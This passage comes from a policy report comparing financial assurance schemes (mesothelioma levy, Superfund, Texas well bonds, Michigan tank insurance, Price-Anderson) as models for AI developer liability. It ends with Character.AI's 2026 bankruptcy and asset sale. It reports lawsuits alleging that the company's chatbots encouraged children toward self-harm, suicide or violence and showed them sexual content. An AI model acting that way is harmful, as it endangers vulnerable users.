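The scheme paid 220 people in 2024–25. From its launch to March 2025 it awarded £335.1 million to 2,290 people, but £57.2 million of that went back to the government to repay earlier benefits. The levy for 2025–26 is £24 million, according to Hansard's *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Levy 2025-26*. Awards rose by 49% for people diagnosed after 4 November 2025, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Asbestos Claims Specialist Solicitors Welcome Increase to Mesothelioma Compensation Scheme Awards*.

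The money can still arrive too late. Mesothelioma usually kills within about two years, and of the 330 people who applied in 2022–23, about 75 were still waiting for a decision at the end of March 2025, at least two years after applying. In most pending cases, the administrator is waiting for enquiries into whether the victim could sue somebody instead.

### How many victims the mandate paid

The scheme's figures give a rough idea of how often the ordinary system fails completely. Great Britain recorded 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, according to *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The scheme paid 220 people in 2024–25, about a tenth of that number. Insurers did not pay all of the other nine-tenths. Some of those victims were never exposed at work, some worked for themselves or for public bodies, and some never claimed or could not prove negligence. The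 comparison is consistent with insurers paying a large share of victims, but it cannot show how many of those payments the mandate produced, because some came from insurance that employers had bought voluntarily before 1972.

Chester Street offers better evidence of what the mandate added, because it had insured workers exposed both before and after cover became compulsory in 1972. When it failed, workers with later exposures had a legal right to full payment, while those with earlier exposures had to rely on a negotiated rescue if their employer had also gone out of business. Even so, the money came from the levy on other insurers, and the compulsory policy mattered because it gave workers a claim on that levy.

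An award at or near full value is much better than the 5% to 10% that the Manville trust has paid for most of its life. The two are not directly comparable, because American victims can claim from several trusts and British awards follow the lower scale of British courts. After the mandate began, Britain also took 42 years to create a fund for people whose insurers could not be traced. The fund pays nothing to anyone diagnosed before 25 July 2012 or to anyone with asbestosis or asbestos-related lung cancer, although diseases other than mesothelioma cause more than half of the roughly 5,000 asbestos deaths a year.

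The levy also does not reward care, because an insurer's share depends on how much business it has now, not on how dangerous its customers were in the 1970s. It works financially because employers must keep buying cover, which guarantees a large market and a continuing supply of insurers to charge. A mandate limited to a few AI developers would give a levy much less to draw on. If two or three insurers covered them all and one withdrew after heavy losses, the others would have to pay for its old policies or leave the market too.

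## United States hazardous waste and Superfund assurance rules

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 governs hazardous waste in the United States. Under EPA rules from 1982, companies that treat, store or dispose of such waste must show in advance how they will pay to close their sites, look after any waste left in the ground and compensate people they injure. Asbestos manufacturers never faced such a duty. But the required coverage can end before the danger does. EPA has also never carried out a broader mandate in the 1980 Superfund law.

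### What a waste site must secure

The owner closes a site by removing the waste or sealing it in place. Under the rules for sites with interim approval, published in the government's online eCFR as *Financial Requirements*, the owner must estimate the cost of closing the site at the point in its working life when closure would be most expensive, using the price an unrelated contractor would charge. The owner cannot subtract the salvage value of equipment, which Colorado had counted towards the Summitville mine bond.

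If waste stays in the ground, the owner must monitor the groundwater and maintain the cover, normally for 30 years. The required assurance is the annual cost of this work multiplied by the number of years, so a landfill that costs $200,000 a year to look after needs $6 million. This sum is cautious in one respect, because the company cannot reduce it by assuming future investment returns. A $6 million trust earning 3.3% above inflation could cover $200,000 a year forever. But regulators can release money as fewer years of care remain, so the fund does not have to last beyond year 30.

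| Duty | Minimum amount | When it normally ends |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the site | Estimated cost of closure | When the regulator accepts that closure is complete |
| Care after closure | Annual cost times years of care | After 30 years, unless the regulator changes the period |
| Injury to others from sudden accidents | $1 million per accident, $2 million a year | When the regulator accepts that closure is complete |
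| Injury to others from gradual releases (landfills, waste ponds and land treatment) | $3 million per accident, $6 million a year | When the regulator accepts that closure is complete |

Under eCFR's *Liability requirements*, a landfill's duty to insure against injuries to its neighbours ends just as its 30 years of post-closure care begin, which leaves a large gap. If the landfill poisons a well 15 years later, an occurrence policy from its working life would pay only for harm that had begun before the policy ended. The minimum amounts of cover have not changed since 1982, while consumer prices have more than tripled. An AI rule that let a developer drop its cover when it withdrew a model would leave the same gap for harms that surfaced afterwards.

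### The instruments and the corporate financial test

A company may use a trust fund, a surety bond, a letter of credit, insurance, or a guarantee from itself or a related company. It can fill a trust fund gradually through yearly payments. Each payment equals the estimated cost minus the fund's current value, divided by the number of years left. For a $10 million closure with 20 years to pay, the first payment is $500,000. After ten payments the fund holds $5 million, ignoring interest. If a new estimate then raises the cost to $25 million, the payment rises to $2 million a year. If the company fails before making the first larger payment, the fund will cover only a fifth of the cost.

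Closure insurance offers stronger protection if the owner gets into financial trouble. An insurer that wants to cancel over unpaid premiums must give 120 days' notice, and the policy stays in force if, before it expires, the owner enters bankruptcy or a regulator orders closure. But the insurer needs only a licence, or eligibility to sell specialist cover, in one state. The rules set no minimum credit rating, and a captive insurer can qualify. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2005) adds that an insurer did not have to tell the environmental regulator if it lost its licence or became insolvent.

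The corporate financial test decides which companies may rely on their own promise. There are two ways to pass. A company with a bond rating of BBB or better qualifies if its tangible net worth is at least $10 million and at least six times the costs it is guaranteeing. Coal self-bonds demand a higher rating, A or better. A company without such a rating needs the same tangible net worth, working capital of at least six times the costs, and two of these three ratios:

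- total liabilities less than twice its net worth;
- annual net income plus depreciation and similar charges greater than a tenth of its total liabilities;
- current assets more than 1.5 times its current liabilities.

Either way, the company must also hold enough assets in the United States. Under the six-times requirement, a company with $60 million in tangible net worth could guarantee up to $10 million of work. GAO criticised the $10 million minimum for tangible net worth in 2005 because EPA had not adjusted it for inflation since 1982, and it was still in the rules in July 2026. The minimum matters mainly for small sites, because the six-times requirement is stricter once costs exceed about $1.7 million.

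A bigger weakness is that the test reacts slowly. If a company that reports by calendar year collapses financially in February, it need not notify the regulator until the end of March of the next year, or replace its guarantee until the end of April, about 14 months after the collapse. A regulator who suspects trouble can demand a replacement within 30 days, but someone has to be watching the company's finances.

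EPA often lacked the staff and data to do so. In a survey for EPA Office of Inspector General's *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017), 19 of 27 respondents at the agency's regional offices called insufficient training and expertise a moderate or extreme barrier to managing assurance. The regions also did not have to check with one another, so a company could exceed its limit by guaranteeing work in several regions, as coal companies could by self-bonding in several states.

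EPA's records in early 2017 showed almost $3 billion of assurance that had expired, was missing or was too small. Some of that total may reflect data errors. But one EPA region knew of 12 facilities without valid assurance in October 2015, with a combined shortfall of $78.2 million, and seven of them still had none in December 2017. State enforcement also varies. Public Health Watch (2024), a news organisation, reported that a 2019 audit in Louisiana found that more than half of the state's hazardous waste facilities had provided no proof that they could pay for closure.

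The inspector general recommended that EPA study the cost of abolishing corporate self-guarantees, which its rules still allow. EPA believed that abolishing them could add substantially to the cost of its rules, according to a 2003 paper, cited by GAO, from an association of state waste officials.

### Care that ends before the hazard

The 30-year post-closure care period was a default, and EPA never determined that waste would be safe by then. Johnson (2017) states this in *Guidelines for Evaluating the Post-Closure Care Period for Hazardous Waste Disposal Facilities*, which is advice from EPA's waste office to regulators. Many hazardous wastes barely break down once buried, and the caps and liners around them have a limited life. Groundwater can also change direction, so a clean test in year 30 does not rule out contamination later.

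Regulators may extend the care period, and the assurance then continues. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Some Safeguards in Place for Long-Term Care of Disposed Hazardous Waste* (2015) found that their choices differed widely. California reviewed sites every ten years and reset the assurance to cover another 30 years. Maryland extended care at one site for ten years and required the assurance to cover ten years of work throughout the extension. For a landfill whose care costs $200,000 a year, California's approach would keep $6 million in place and Maryland's $2 million. New York required perpetual care for units that did not meet current standards. Virginia ended care early at a site it judged stable and dropped the financial assurance, though it still required yearly certification of maintenance and monitoring.

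An extension helps only if someone is still there to pay for it. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed in the first section, about 21% of companies would survive 30 years. A regulator that waits until year 30 to ask for more money will often be too late unless the existing bond, policy or trust is still in place.

By 2015, more than 1,500 hazardous waste units had closed with waste in the ground. The EPA's inspector general estimated that 54% of those in permitted care would reach the end of their care period within ten years, after which federal waste rules require no further periodic reviews. A leak can go unnoticed even during care. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Does Not Consistently Monitor Hazardous Waste Units* (2021) reports that regulators had not inspected 339 of 687 such facilities once every two or three years, as EPA policy required.

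According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, state waste officials have asked EPA to reverse the default and presume that care continues for as long as hazardous waste remains, unless the owner can show that it is unnecessary. This would put the burden of proof on the owner, but it would also require a solvent owner to keep paying for a site that might never leak.

### The Exide plant in Vernon

The closure bond for a lead battery recycling plant in Vernon, California, covered the plant, but pollution had spread into the surrounding neighbourhoods. Metal and battery companies had used the site for about 90 years by the time it closed. Exide Technologies took it over in 2000 and ran it under temporary state authorisations. GAO's 2005 report had already listed Exide among the bankrupt companies whose many contaminated sites made settlements hard to negotiate.

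California's Department of Toxic Substances Control recorded 58 hazardous waste violations at Exide's plant over 15 years. Air regulators forced the plant to stop operating in 2014, and the department denied it a permit the next year. By then, the company had acknowledged that soil tests found high levels of lead and arsenic beyond its property line.

Public Health Watch reports that Exide had guaranteed $11 million for closure through a surety bond. It had also promised nearly $37 million for a wider lead cleanup, including $9 million for surrounding neighbourhoods. Officials later settled its liabilities at $50 million. The department told Capital & Main, a California news outlet, that it had secured $26.4 million in assurance for the facility, a figure that may combine the bond with later guarantees.

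The state had been late to demand financial assurance from Exide. During an earlier Exide bankruptcy, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that the department could have required assurance for cleaning up contamination but never had. A later order required Exide to investigate pollution in the surrounding area and guarantee the cost of cleanup, according to Recycling Today.

Exide filed for bankruptcy for the third time in May 2020, this time to liquidate. That October, a court let it abandon the Vernon plant and released the company and certain investors and creditors from financial liability for the contamination, according to DTSC's *Exide Technologies, LLC Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020). The judge found that abandoning the plant posed no "imminent" threat, according to ABC7's *Exide allowed to abandon Vernon battery recycling plant* (2020). Claims Journal (2020) reported that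 the US Department of Justice had supported the plan. The state appealed. A court-approved trust took over the property to clean it up as far as the trust's funds allowed.

The $11 million bond was far smaller than the cleanup costs. A tent-like shell that kept toxic dust inside the remaining building cost $800,000 a month, so the bond would have paid for the shell alone for less than 14 months. In 2016 the state planned to spend $176 million on nearby properties, according to Construction & Demolition Recycling's *California proposes funding for Exide battery plant demo*. In October 2020 the state auditor expected the cleanup to need nearly $400 million more, Courthouse News reported. By autumn 2024 the cleanup had cost more than $750 million, and the state had collected $29 million from Exide, less than 4% of the cost. Public Health Watch expected the total to approach $1 billion.

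A more accurate closure estimate would not have filled this gap, because closure assurance pays for work at the site, and EPA says the neighbourhood cleanup extends 1.7 miles from the plant. Regulators can require separate assurance for pollution that has spread, but they usually need evidence of it first, and by then the company may be too weak financially to buy cover. The minimum injury cover for gradual releases, $3 million, would have added little, because it is 0.4% of what the cleanup had cost by 2024.

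California has since tightened its rules and must now reassess each company's assurance every five years. In 2024 it proposed raising the assurance for closing Ecobat, the state's only remaining lead battery recycler, from $8.3 million to more than $25 million. Assurance for later maintenance and monitoring would rise from about $550,000 to $3 million. These larger estimates still cover only the site itself, although the state ordered more soil testing in nearby neighbourhoods that July.

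### Section 108(b): a mandate without a rule

The 1976 law leaves out some dangerous businesses. EPA excludes several kinds of mining waste from its hazardous waste rules, and a factory that stores its own waste for no more than 90 days generally needs no financial assurance. The second exemption covered Standard Chlorine's chemical plant in Delaware, which had two major spills in the 1980s, one of them 569,000 gallons. Metachem bought the plant in 1998 and declared bankruptcy in 2002. By 2005 EPA had spent about $28 million there and expected the total to reach $100 million.

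Congress had given EPA a way to fill such gaps. Section 108(b) of the 1980 Superfund law told the government to require assurance from risky classes of facilities, "consistent with the degree and duration of the risk" from hazardous substances. It set a deadline of December 1983 for naming the first industries. The requirements themselves could come no earlier than five years after the law passed, and they had no deadline.

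EPA missed the 1983 deadline. An agency official said that year that EPA lacked the resources, but GAO found that it had never asked Congress for money to do the work. In 1987, GAO called for a timetable. In 2005, it called for EPA to carry out the mandate, and it repeated that call in 2006.

Environmental groups eventually forced EPA to act through the courts. In 2009 a federal court in California ruled against EPA over the missed deadline, and that July the agency named hardrock mining as its first priority. EPA had still not proposed a rule by 2014, when the Idaho Conservation League and other groups went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In January 2016 the court approved a timetable that the groups and EPA had agreed on. It required a proposal that December and a final decision a year later, but left EPA free to decide against a rule.

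EPA published the proposal in the Federal Register in January 2017. One version would have required every mine operator to obtain third-party assurance or fund a trust, while the other would have also let companies self-guarantee if they passed a financial test. On December 1, 2017, under a new administration, EPA decided to adopt neither version, and it published that decision in February 2018.

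EPA argued that modern mining practices and existing state and federal rules had already reduced the risk that taxpayers would have to pay. It estimated that the proposal would cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year and save the government about $15 million a year. The savings estimate included cleanup bills that would move from taxpayers to companies, but not the benefit of any pollution that companies might have prevented because they had to pay for assurance. Mining companies said the requirement would duplicate the bonds they already posted, and that the extra coverage would be expensive or impossible to buy.

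Opponents pointed to the continuing costs to the public. A 2004 inspector general's report, which GAO cites, estimated that 63 hardrock sites on the Superfund priority list would cost up to $7.8 billion to clean up, with taxpayers paying $2.4 billion. EPA answered that many of the worst sites came from older practices, which is a fair objection to using them to predict how a new mine will perform. But a recent mine's clean record is also weak evidence, because acid drainage can take years to appear. The bonds that EPA relied on have also often been based on low estimates.

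The appeals court upheld EPA's decision in July 2019. It accepted the agency's reading that "risk" in section 108(b) meant the financial risk of taxpayers paying for cleanups, rather than the danger to health or the environment. Under that reading, a hazardous industry may need no new assurance if other programmes make it unlikely that taxpayers will have to pay. The court deferred to the agency under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, but the justices said that earlier rulings based on it still stood.

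In December 2020 EPA also declined to set requirements for the other industries it had been considering: chemical manufacturing, petroleum and coal products, and electric power. As of 2026, EPA still appears not to have used the mandate, 46 years after Congress passed it. Congress instead revived the taxes that once paid for Superfund cleanups, on chemicals in 2021 and crude oil in 2022. These taxes spread some of the cost across industry, but the rate doesn't depend on how careful a company is.

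## Evidence that assurance can work, from oil wells, fuel tanks and nuclear plants

EPA has never used its Superfund mandate, so nobody can measure what it would have achieved. Researchers have measured the effects of requiring bonds from oil and gas producers in Texas and private insurance for underground fuel tanks in Michigan. Pollution fell in both cases. The evidence from nuclear power is weaker because one national system covers every US plant, leaving no comparison group. But the system's rules deal directly with costs and injuries that may appear decades later.

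### Bonds for every oil producer in Texas

Operators are supposed to plug a well with cement once it stops producing, because otherwise oil and salty water can leak through it into groundwater. If the operator goes out of business before plugging the well, it becomes an orphan well and the state has to plug it. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made every producer post a bond.

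Many Texas producers were judgment-proof. About 5,300 companies produced oil or gas there in 2001, most with annual revenue below $1 million. In 2001 and 2002 the state collected only a third of the fines it imposed for oil and gas violations. The rest usually went unpaid because the company had closed and had no assets. These figures are from an earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015).

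Texas had introduced bonds in 1991, but a company with a clean four-year record could pay $100 a year instead, an option known as the Good Guy Fee. Operators chose it in 76% of licence renewals. A law passed in June 2001 abolished the fee. Producers then had to post $2 per foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

Almost all of them bought a surety bond or letter of credit instead of depositing cash. Sureties usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but companies with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10% to 15% and have to put up collateral. A trusted operator with ten wells might therefore pay $500 a year for its $25,000 bond, while a risky one might pay $3,750.

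Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first applied, so companies that needed bonds in March were much like those that needed them in November. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of bonded and unbonded companies in the same month. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana to check whether a national trend explained the results.

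Many small producers left. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, shows the share of companies that gave up their licences each year, counting only those that were producing before 1997.

| Size of company | Year before the change | Year of the change | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
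| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The companies that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. Much of their production continued under new owners. Among the smaller companies' most productive leases, 12.8% changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after. Output fell by about 5% at the smallest 80% of companies and did not change at the largest.

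Environmental results also improved. Before the rule, companies that shut down left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. The drop was 65% when Boomhower gave more weight to companies with more leases. Violations of water protection and plugging rules fell by about 24%, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the improvement came from small drillers. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs.

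The blowout figure is the least certain, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower had to rely on statewide totals. Blowouts fell 51% relative to Louisiana, with a margin of error running from about 5% to more than 90%. The result for orphan wells is firmer, because the drop came just as the first bonded companies began to close and the comparison with Louisiana gives almost the same estimate.

### Wells that the bonds could not pay for

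The Texas bonds worked mainly by keeping weak operators out of the business, and did much less to pay for cleanup. The legislature set the bond amounts in 1991, according to *RRC Sunset Review Part III* by the oil and gas lawyer John McFarland. A $25,000 bond for ten wells comes to $2,500 a well, and a $50,000 bond for 99 wells to about $505. Texas expected to spend $303 million on about 6,000 abandoned wells, or roughly $50,000 each, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015.

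The number of orphan wells in Texas fell from about 18,000 in 2002 to 9,372 in April 2016, according to TIPRO (2023), an association of independent producers. The state was also plugging wells at its own expense, so the bonds explain only part of that fall. The number has been growing more recently, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*.

Operators can also postpone plugging. *Texas Railroad Commission to update inactive well rules* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) reports that Texas used to let them keep inactive wells indefinitely and that its regulator was revising those rules in September 2026. A well can count as active if it produces one barrel a month for a year. *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that companies often keep a little oil flowing to avoid a plugging bill of tens of thousands of dollars.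 A bond has no effect on such a well until its owner fails, and by then the owner may have many more of them.

Other states have similar gaps. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study published by Resources for the Future, found that bonds were too small to cover the cost of plugging orphan wells in 11 of 13 states. New Mexico has plugged about 1,000 wells at public expense in 20 years (Hedden, 2026, *New Mexico Demands Higher Oil Well Bonding*). Its regulators voted in July 2026 to require more assurance for high-risk sites, but *Plugging the gap* (2026), by the energy finance research group IEEFA, found that the state's orphan wells were still multiplying faster than it could plug them. National estimates range from 120,000 to 130,000 unplugged orphan wells (Brown, 2026, *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply*). Many of those wells predate any serious bonding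 rule, so the total does not show how well current bonds work.

The minimum bond for an oil and gas lease on federal land stayed at $10,000 from the mid-twentieth century until 2024. Some companies covered all their federal wells with a single nationwide bond, which averaged $671 a well, according to Bureau of Land Management (BLM) figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that BLM had identified 89 new orphan wells in less than two years. In 2024 BLM raised the minimum to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. BLM's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) then proposed returning to the old minimums, which the SBA Office of Advocacy gives as $10,000 a lease or $25,000 a state. BLM had already postponed the deadline for the $500,000 statewide bond to June 2027, so the higher amount may never take full effect.

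### Fuel tanks and the price of risk

The tanks and pipes under a petrol station can corrode for years before they leak. Federal rules require their owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup. Many states set up public funds to help owners do this, and these funds typically charge every owner the same fee whatever the condition of its tanks.

Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the mid-1990s, while surrounding states kept theirs. Owners in Michigan then had to turn to private insurers, who charge more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used this difference to test whether pricing by risk prevents leaks, comparing changes in Michigan and its neighbours before and after the switch with 14 years of data on individual facilities.

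Suppose new pipes would cut a station's chance of a leak from 4% to 1% a year. If a cleanup costs $125,000, the expected cost falls from $5,000 to $1,250 a year. An insurer that prices by risk can cut the premium by up to $3,750. Under a flat fee, the owner would save nothing and so would have little reason to replace the pipes before they leaked.

After the switch, the number of tanks with leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the neighbouring states. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, the researchers' Cato Institute summary, puts the reduction at more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average, so the state avoided roughly $400 million in cleanup costs. Both systems promised to pay for cleanups, so the difference came from how they charged for it. More than 30 states were still running public funds in 2012, some of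 them close to insolvency.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, blame the judgment-proof problem for the weaker effect of fines after a leak. They also found fewer leaks in seven states that required private insurance, although Boomhower cautions that statewide totals reveal little about how individual companies responded.

The Michigan result covers only one state, and owners who expect a leak to raise their premiums have a reason not to report it. Private insurance can also be worse than a public fund at covering leaks discovered late. Federal rules allow claims-made policies for fuel tanks, provided owners have six months after a policy ends to report a leak that began before it ended. If an owner closes a station, drops the insurance and finds a leak two years later, the policy may pay nothing. A public fund can cover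 old leaks, so switching to private insurance may prevent more pollution but leave some of the remaining damage uninsured.

### Saving up to dismantle a reactor

Every nuclear plant will eventually need dismantling, and its owner must set aside money for the work while the plant is still earning. The money usually goes into a trust outside the owner's control. Owners report on their funds to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least every two years, and every year as closure approaches. If the estimated cost rises or investments do badly, the commission can require the owner to add money while the plant still has income. Regulated utilities could also pass the cost on to electricity customers, which mine operators selling metal on a world market cannot do.

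Like any fund that a company fills gradually, this one can fall short if the reactor closes early. Owners can take up to 60 years to finish dismantling. The fund can grow during that time, but the owner may also fail before the work is done.

Nuclear decommissioning funds have been used in practice. Twenty reactors at 15 plants were being dismantled or would be soon, according to EESI (2021), an energy policy institute. But these funds pay for a known job and do not compensate people who fall ill. A claim for a cancer diagnosed decades after a radiation release would fall under the plant's liability cover, which is governed by a separate law.

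### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies did not want to build reactors while facing unlimited liability for an accident. The Act limits what the industry must pay and secures money up to that limit. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
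|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge if claims exceed the first two layers | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay premiums only for the first layer. The premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover. Owners owe the second layer only if an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, and they then owe an equal share for each reactor, wherever the accident happened, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The commission adjusts the limit for inflation every five years. Owners also pay no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so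 collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The system's main test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any money they didn't spend, which some did. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. By then, claims and legal costs had reached about $71 million.

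The Act gives late claims some protection. If claims are likely to use more than 15% of the money available, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the money, and the plan must set some aside for injuries people may not discover until later. The original Manville trust reserved nothing for future claimants. For accidents that the commission declares "extraordinary", companies give up the defence that a claim came too late if the person sues within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. The commission decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify.

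Even with money reserved for late claims, a victim still has to prove what caused the illness. Researchers have followed about 94,000 survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan and found that their cancer risk was still elevated 60 years later, according to a draft report attached to Hanson's *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021). A very high dose, one gray, raised the rate of solid cancers in men by about 20%. So among 120 men with solid cancer who had received that dose, radiation would have caused about 20 of the cases, and doctors could not tell which. If a court required each man to show that radiation was the more likely cause, none could do so with these figures alone. Genetic markers may eventually identify tumours caused by radiation, according to the draft.

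### Known hazards and costs left to the public

Regulators in all three industries can count the hazards and identify the owners. Texas knew the number and depth of each producer's wells, fuel tanks are at known addresses, and every reactor has a licence. Inspectors can test a tank or a well casing, and past cleanups show roughly what the next one will cost. Insurers have far less experience with severe reactor accidents, so they rely on engineering models and regular specialist inspections. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites these methods in proposing similar insurance for AI developers.

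The benefits researchers measured in Texas and Michigan appeared within a few years. Neither study shows whether a bond or policy would still pay 30 years after its buyer had closed. Boomhower counted orphan wells, rule violations and blowouts, but did not track groundwater for decades. A study of company closures would not capture the kind of damage found near Midland, Texas. Officials there first noticed salty water in a reserve supply in 2003 and came to suspect a small oil company that ran wells and a waste disposal well nearby, according to Inside Climate News.

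Price-Anderson has never had to pay for a major disaster. Three Mile Island used about half of the $140 million that private insurers had available at the time. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times the $16 billion or so that the US system could now raise. Victims would depend on Congress for anything above that amount, and plant owners pay nothing towards the risk that Congress might have to cover. Trout replies that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway, so a secured sum far larger than those assets protects victims better than unlimited liability would.

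Most of that $16 billion is also a promise, because owners don't pay into the second layer until an accident happens. Spreading the promise across the industry makes it safer than one company's self-guarantee, but an accident could lead regulators to shut similar reactors just as their owners had to pay. The pool also shrinks as reactors leave it. With 60 reactors instead of 95, the second layer would fall from $15 billion to about $9.5 billion.

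New reactor designs will make past experience a poorer guide. In 2021 the commission recommended renewing the Act for 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy such designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead renewed it until the end of 2065.

Neither the decommissioning funds nor Price-Anderson provides a permanent place for spent fuel. The federal government agreed to take it, but the country still had no permanent disposal site when Holt reviewed the problem for Congress in *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2021). Taxpayers have paid plant owners billions of dollars in damages because the government has not collected the fuel.

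## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the insurance AI companies can buy

The owner of a nuclear plant must save for dismantling it while the plant still earns money, but AI developers in the United States have no general duty to secure money for people their products may harm. So when the chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of children who had used its product, nobody held a bond or trust fund for its users. Anyone with an unpaid claim had to seek payment from the proceeds of a sale, any insurance the company had chosen to buy, or a richer defendant.

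### The lawsuits and the bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on AI at Google, launched Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023 after raising $150 million.

In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then alleged that the company's chatbots had shown their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's claims proceed against the company, its founders and Google. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers described the core question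 as whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product.

The case ended without a verdict on that question. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including two suicides, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. CNN counts five settled cases, including Garcia's. The companies did not announce what they would pay. A day after news of the settlements, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

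Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

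The largest of those costs was computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises reporting by the news outlet 404 Media on the figures Adams gave the court. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and roughly $2.5 million a month on salaries and benefits. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, so even after two years of cuts, computing alone cost more than the company had earned in its best month. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

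Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.AI said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them. This is the company's own account, but its computing and revenue figures support it. The case is therefore poor evidence that injury claims can bankrupt an AI developer. It does show that a developer, like the coal companies, can fail for commercial reasons before paying people with claims against it.

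The company could have afforded some security early on. If it had put $20 million of the $150 million it raised in 2023 into an independent trust, that money would still have been there in October 2026. By then the company was losing $20 million in less than two and a half months, and a business losing money that fast has nothing to set aside for people who may sue in ten years.

### Selling the product without the old claims

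Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets, with court approval, "free and clear" of claims against the company. Creditors keep their claims but must collect from the sale money instead of from the business. The buyer runs the product, and the old company pays out what it can and closes. Buyers pay more for a business without lawsuits attached, so this can benefit creditors too. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice that Character.AI posted in November, proposed selling substantially all the company's assets in this way.

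Two buyers won the auction in December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that an investment fund backs the buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and they were planned to close about December 31.

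Smirks and Pangs had signed a contract in November, when the price was $10 million. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract required a court order, before closing, that declared the buyer free of liability for "any user interactions" and imposed no obligations the buyer had not accepted. If the judge agrees, the same chatbots can keep talking to the same adult users under a new owner, but anyone the chatbots harmed in 2024 will have a claim only against the old company.

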